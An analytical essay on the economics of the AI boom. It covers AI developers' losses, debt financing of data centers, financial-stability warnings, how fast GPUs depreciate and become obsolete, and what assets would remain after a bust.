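Janeway's second condition, that competing suppliers can all make money, has not been met. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. These losses do not prove that competition has driven prices down to marginal cost, because developers also spend heavily on research and on training new models, and could lose money even if they priced their existing models well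 above marginal cost.

The evidence on whether AI is becoming a commodity is also mixed. A year earlier, OpenAI's revenue was more than twice Anthropic's, and now it is much lower than Anthropic's. Part of the gap comes from accounting, since Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full. The rest could mean that customers see real differences between models and will pay for the one they prefer. It could also mean that customers switch easily, so a company's lead may not last long enough to pay for its data centers.

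Revenue alone cannot settle the focus test, because Janeway asks whether a technology can raise productivity across the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent so far, or about 0.6 percent together with the stock-market boom. Most of the construction money is spent on imports, which limits the effect on GDP. These GDP gains come from spending on AI rather than from using it, so they could disappear when construction slows.

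Furman's finding is weaker evidence against AI than it may look, because a researcher looking for productivity gains four years after Edison's power station opened would have found very little. But the same defense could be made for almost any technology. If Janeway's theory allows fifty years for the benefits to appear, small gains in 2026 can't show whether AI is a general-purpose technology or a disappointing one.

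### Locus: who is paying for the data centers

Janeway's other test concerns borrowing, and the sums involved are much larger than when he applied it to AI in 2025. Four large technology companies planned to spend more than $740 billion in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). In 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had already put a record 60 percent of their operating cash flow into capital spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025).

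Borrowing has grown too. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). That is about 40 percent of the four giants' planned spending, although the two groups of companies may not match exactly and some of the bonds may replace older debt. In July, the blog DSHR (2026) quoted the economist Torsten Slok's estimate that AI accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. AI also received 87 percent of venture-capital funding. The expected bond total is roughly eight times Oracle's $38 billion, which Janeway treated as an early sign of leverage.

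Whether this makes the boom dangerous depends on whether one uses Janeway's 2018 test, which treats bonds as safe, or his stricter 2025 test. Several writers on AI side with the later test. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* (2026) describes a stock-market bubble that rests on a credit bubble. It finds the credit bubble more worrying because defaults can spread through the financial system, whereas a fall in share prices destroys wealth on paper.

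If the big platforms borrowed 40 percent of what they spend on new data centers and paid the rest from profits, they would still have more of their own money than debt in them, and they could repay the debt from their other businesses. Specialized cloud companies and AI developers have much less to fall back on, and their lenders depend more directly on AI revenue. The situation resembles the telecom boom, in which carriers that borrowed heavily went bankrupt without bringing down the banks.

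The Bank of England is more worried about where the losses would fall. Its Financial Stability Report of November 2026 warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Lenders who cannot tell which companies owe money to which may reduce lending to all of them, which can spread trouble from one borrower to healthy ones. The journalist Derek Thompson has published an argument that the AI build-out combines loose credit, real estate, technology and government policy, each of which has fed earlier infrastructure bubbles. The people involved understand their own part of the business and assume that someone else understands the rest.

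Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip company shares fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors worried about financing and about returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-center construction. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) notes that Taiwan's share index had its largest one-day fall ever in points, though the index had risen so far that the same percentage fall now meant a much larger drop in points.

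This was not yet the crash that Naughton expected. The median fall in Gildea's historical busts was 58 percent over three years, and by early December the Nasdaq was still close to its level of 5 November. Share prices also cannot show whether borrowers are in trouble. The Irish Times article argues that a longer boom with more financial engineering will do more damage when it ends, which would support Janeway's wish for the boom to end early.

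Money was still available. In October, the Semafor journalist Albergotti (2026) had predicted in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* that a shortage of money would not derail AI. On 19 November, two weeks after the Nasdaq's fall, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, which Global Rift calls the largest in history. Janeway considers this kind of funding the safest.

But Anthropic has also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, eleven times what it raised, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Although these commitments are not loans, the company has to pay whether or not its revenue keeps growing, unless its suppliers agree to change them. Some of those suppliers may have borrowed to build the data centers Anthropic promised to use.

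## How long AI data centers and their parts stay useful

If companies that borrowed heavily go bankrupt, their data centers will pass to new owners, who will benefit only if the equipment is still worth running. Railways and fiber had decades of use ahead of them when their builders failed. Most of the money in an AI data center is spent on chips, which age much faster.

### What the money buys

The industry measures data centers by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of this, or 68 percent, pays for computing hardware. The other $14 billion covers land, the building, electrical and cooling equipment, and construction labor.

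Analysts disagree about the smaller items. The investment research firm Bernstein puts generators and turbines at about 6 percent of the total, transformers at 5 percent, and backup power and cooling at 4 percent each, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the building at 5 percent and cooling at 8 percent, but leaves out power plants because it assumes the owner buys electricity. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts networking at 3 to 5 percent and cooling at 15 to 20 percent.

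The best evidence on service lives comes from the companies. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects the company's data-center space and power to last 15 to 20 years, in remarks quoted by Stratechery. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models power projects with a midpoint in year 13, which implies a life of about 25 years. Companies list useful lives of five or six years for servers and networking equipment in their filings, according to IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026).

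| Part | Share of construction cost | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and other computing hardware | about 68% | 5–6 years in company accounts |
| Network links | 3–5%, some of it within computing hardware | 5–6 years in company accounts |
| Cooling | 4–8%, or 15–20% in one estimate | perhaps as long as the building, if new chips can use it |
| Building | about 5% | 15–20 years |
| Grid connection: transformers | about 5% | 15–20 years |
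| Backup power | about 4% | 15–20 years at most |
| On-site generators and turbines | about 6% | about 25 years |
| Land | no separate estimate | does not wear out |
| *For comparison: railway route* | | a century or more, with new track |
| *For comparison: fiber and its ducts* | | decades |

The shares come from different estimates, so they do not add up to 100 percent.

Railways and fiber needed replacement parts too. Railway companies have to renew track and sleepers, but the strip of land between two cities is still valuable a century later, as Transformer points out. Much of the cost of fiber is in digging trenches and laying ducts, and putting better cable in them later is relatively cheap. Bowley writes in *After the AI boom* that much of the fiber from the 1990s still carries traffic because its owners replaced the electronics at each end.

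An AI data center could get new chips in the same way, but the chips are its most expensive part. On Epoch AI's figures, the owner would have to spend another $30 billion to keep using $14 billion of land, building and equipment. The old building also may not suit the new chips, which can require different power and cooling.

### Why delay matters

Suppose an asset has an economic life of L years but stands idle for the first T of them. If every year of use is worth the same, the share of its value left is:

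share left = 1 − T/L

After five idle years, a 50-year asset keeps 90 percent of its value and a 5-year asset keeps nothing. For Epoch AI's $44 billion data center, assume that the computing hardware lasts six years and everything else lasts 20. After five idle years, what remains is:

$30 billion × (1 − 5/6) + $14 billion × (1 − 5/20) = $15.5 billion

After five years, the data center would keep 35 percent of its original cost, while a fiber network with an assumed life of 30 years would keep 83 percent. After ten idle years, about as long as much of the dark fiber waited, the data center would keep 16 percent and the fiber 67 percent.

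This simplification leaves out the cost of maintaining an idle site and counts a benefit in twenty years as equal to one next year. It also treats demand as constant, although fiber was more useful in the 2010s than it would have been in 2002 because people had more to send over it. Chips don't gain from waiting in this way if better ones arrive in the meantime.

The length of the delay depends on why the builder failed. Telecom companies laid cable for traffic that did not exist. Many AI chips already have paying customers, so if debt bankrupted the company that owned them, the chips could keep running under a new owner. Then T would be close to zero, and even short-lived equipment would be useful.

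### Depreciation and Burry's charge

How long a company expects its chips to last also affects how profitable it appears. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years a company expects to use it. A company that buys $60 billion of chips records a cost of $10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, or $20 billion a year if it expects them to last three.

Suppose the company earns $25 billion a year before depreciation. It reports a profit of $15 billion with the six-year estimate and $5 billion with the three-year one, although it has the same cash either way. If it uses the six-year estimate and the chips are worthless after three years, it still has $30 billion to write off.

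Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, says the big technology companies depreciate their data-center equipment over too many years. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, a vendor's guide, says Amazon, Microsoft and Google had lengthened the assumed lives of their servers from three or four years to six by 2023. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five.

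The companies reply that old chips still work. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, says A100 chips sold six years ago are running at full utilization. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. But the accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a working chip doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough.

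Chris Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, thinks six years is a reasonable life and that the trouble is the even yearly charge. He works through the case of an H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100, bought in late 2023 for $40,000 including its share of the server and network. Rented out 70 percent of the time, it brings in the following cash after running costs:

| Year | Cash after running costs | Even depreciation | Profit |
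|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | about $25,800 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | about $11,100 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | about $8,000 |
| 4–6, each (assumed rent) | about $12,000 | $6,667 | about $5,300 |

Half of the cash came in the first two years, so leaving the chip idle for that time would have cost the owner half of the earnings, while the delay formula gives a loss of only a third. But those were years of shortage and very high rents, so an idle year in a glut would cost less.

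Spreading a chip's cost evenly over its life makes new chips look especially profitable, and a fast-growing company owns mostly new chips. If the stock of chips grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of them are no more than two years old. Zeoli calculates that depreciation then equals 31 percent of the cash the chips bring in, but would rise to 40 percent if growth stopped. Profit margins would therefore fall by about nine percentage points even if every chip kept working. People who lend against chips usually want to be repaid within three to five years, which suggests they have noticed how early the chips bring in money.

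### Wear and obsolescence

Some pessimists, including Bowley, say AI chips last one to three years. Zeoli traces this figure to a 2024 post that quoted an unnamed architect at Google's parent company. Another common figure, that 9 percent of chips fail each year, comes from Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model. In 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and memory caused 220 interruptions. But Meta counted interruptions rather than permanent failures, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

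Data on actual replacements look much better. On Delta, an American research supercomputer, operators replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. The data included only six replacements and covered the H100s for only 146 days, so they cannot show how chips wear in their seventh year. But Google kept renting out an older model, the P100, until nine years after its launch, and Microsoft kept renting out another, the V100, for eight years. Both companies withdrew the chips for reasons other than failure.

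A chip becomes obsolete when customers will no longer pay enough to cover its running costs. Amazon rented out A100 chips for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 they rented for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18 percent a year. Running one costs about 40 cents an hour, of which 5 cents is for electricity and the rest is mainly for space in a data center. If rents kept falling at the same rate, they would reach 40 cents after five to seven more years, when the A100 was 11 to 13 years old.

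Owners will probably retire most A100s sooner. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main software after eight years, and owners with limited electricity may replace old chips with new ones that do more work with the same power. Still, a useful life of six years or more looks realistic for chips at recent rental prices.

### What older chips earned in 2026

Those rents depended on a shortage. One-year contracts for the H100 fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Prices rose as demand for AI grew and expensive memory led some companies to delay or abandon new data centers, though people had expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to make the H100 much cheaper. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

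In August, the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* also reports that when a contract for some H100s expired, CoreWeave immediately rented them again for 95 percent of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in publicizing its best contracts, but SemiAnalysis found the same shortage across the market.

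A chip can keep becoming obsolete even while its rent rises. In spring 2026, the shortage raised rents for both Blackwell chips and the older H200, but the investor Tomasz Tunguz found that the gap between them had widened to $1.80 an hour. He took this as a sign that the H200 was losing value.

For now, rents are better evidence than resale prices of how long AI chips stay useful. The big cloud companies do sell older chips to smaller ones, according to the trade blog Hashrate Index, but few used AI chips are resold, and IntuitionLabs warns that its own price list does not record completed sales.

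By late November the shortage was easing. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that rents were still up for the year but the prices customers paid for AI output had fallen sharply. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", and brokers said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. Michael Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by almost 30 percent and that Anthropic was returning chips.

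The 2026 evidence therefore contradicts the claim that chips are useless after three years, but it doesn't show what they would earn after a bust. Rents could fall a long way before owners had reason to switch the chips off. Suppose a new owner buys a three-year-old H100 from a bankrupt company for $4,000 and runs it for four more years, 6,132 hours a year. The purchase price works out to about 16 cents an hour. With running costs of 40 cents an hour, the owner breaks even at 56 cents, less than a quarter of the $2.35 that customers were paying in March.

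This is how Janeway expects investors' losses to help later users. With chips, though, the benefit lasts only about four years. Then someone has to buy new chips at full price, whereas the new owners of fiber cable never had to buy replacements.

### What would remain besides the chips

Laurie Smith of the British innovation foundation Nesta accepts that AI hardware will not last as long as bridges or fiber. But Nesta's *What is left if the AI bubble bursts?* lists eight other possible legacies, starting with electricity. Ben Thompson of Stratechery agrees about power and adds chip factories. He has long worried about the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips, and he thinks the AI boom has pushed companies and the US government to invest in American factories.

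Thompson hopes that bankruptcies will wipe out the cost of building new power stations and leave cheap electricity for everybody else. This works best for solar and nuclear power, whose fuel costs little or nothing, and less well for the gas plants that many data centers use. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* estimates that gas power for a site with 500,000 chips costs 14.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that a 20 percent change in the cost of building the plant changes that cost by about 6 percent. Construction therefore accounts for about 29 percent of the cost of the power, and wiping it out would still leave a cost of about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Other users also need a grid connection to get the power, as Nesta points out.

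The sites may be hard to reuse. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist, told the publication Transformer that AI data centers are poor at storage and most ordinary computing, and that many are far from users. Distance should matter less if the sites keep running AI. A reader of the article replied that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer.

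Carlota Perez rejects the comparison with railways. She told Transformer that infrastructure opens up markets, whereas AI data centers are production capacity, more like expensive steel plants, and sell their output over the existing internet. But Janeway counts power stations, which are production capacity too, among the useful legacies of a bubble. A steel plant can also raise productivity, as long as it keeps operating.

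A trained model is a file of numbers that can be copied at almost no cost. It does not wear out, but competitors soon overtake it. Thompson says the best models often keep their lead for only weeks. An overtaken model may lose its customers, but it can still do everything it did before. If a developer went bankrupt, the models it had published for anyone to download would remain available, but a company that bought its private models might leave them unused.

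In December 2023, before most of the present spending, the writer Cory Doctorow divided technology bubbles into those that leave something behind and those that leave nothing, in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* He contrasted WorldCom, whose fraud left fiber in the ground, with Enron, which left the world worse off. He expected an AI bust to leave small models that run on ordinary computers, and people who knew how to work with them. He doubted that the largest models would survive, because even someone who bought the servers for almost nothing would have to pay for the electricity.

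That doubt now looks weak, since AI revenue has grown enormously and electricity is a small part of what it costs to rent a chip. But Doctorow also included the cost of training new models, which is part of why OpenAI still loses money. His argument for the value of the skilled people the boom leaves behind looks stronger. During the dot-com boom, large numbers of young people, many of them from the arts, learned to program and went on to build things after the crash. AI engineers could do the same, though their skills would fade if they spent years out of work.

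Nesta also expects some benefit from preparations for AI. Companies that want to use AI have to repair old systems that keep their data in unusable forms, and those repairs are useful even if the AI project fails. The data AI companies have collected might also be valuable to a new owner, but the companies did not always have permission to collect it.

### Who could use the surplus

Bowley's main objection is that an AI surplus could stay private even if the hardware became cheap, because a few companies control most AI chips, models and software. Fiber networks, by contrast, used open standards, so anyone could build a website or an online service without asking the cable's owner.

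Fiber and AI chips differ less than this contrast suggests. Private companies owned the fiber too, and it became cheap because competing owners needed customers. Someone who rents an AI chip can run a freely available model on it without permission from OpenAI or Google, although the chip usually depends on Nvidia's software. After a bust, the number of separate owners trying to rent out their chips would matter most.

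A bankruptcy could put more chips on the market, but a lender or buyer would probably take over a whole site and keep renting out its computing time rather than sell the chips separately. Loan agreements forbid CoreWeave and two other specialized cloud companies, IREN and Nscale, from selling their servers in the ordinary course of business, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Operators also rarely move a server rack after installing it, mainly because it needs power.

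That would help new users if the buyer wanted outside customers. But the most likely buyers are companies with enough money to survive the crash, and Transformer suggests they might buy computing power for cents on the dollar to speed up their own research. The big platforms that own much of the capacity are also unlikely to go bankrupt. They could rent out their surplus cheaply, or use it themselves and cancel orders for new chips.

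Nesta suggests that governments plan in advance to buy AI equipment after a crash and use it for weather forecasting, science and economic modeling. Governments would have to act quickly, because if one took three years to buy chips with six useful years left, half of the chips' value would be gone before anyone used them.
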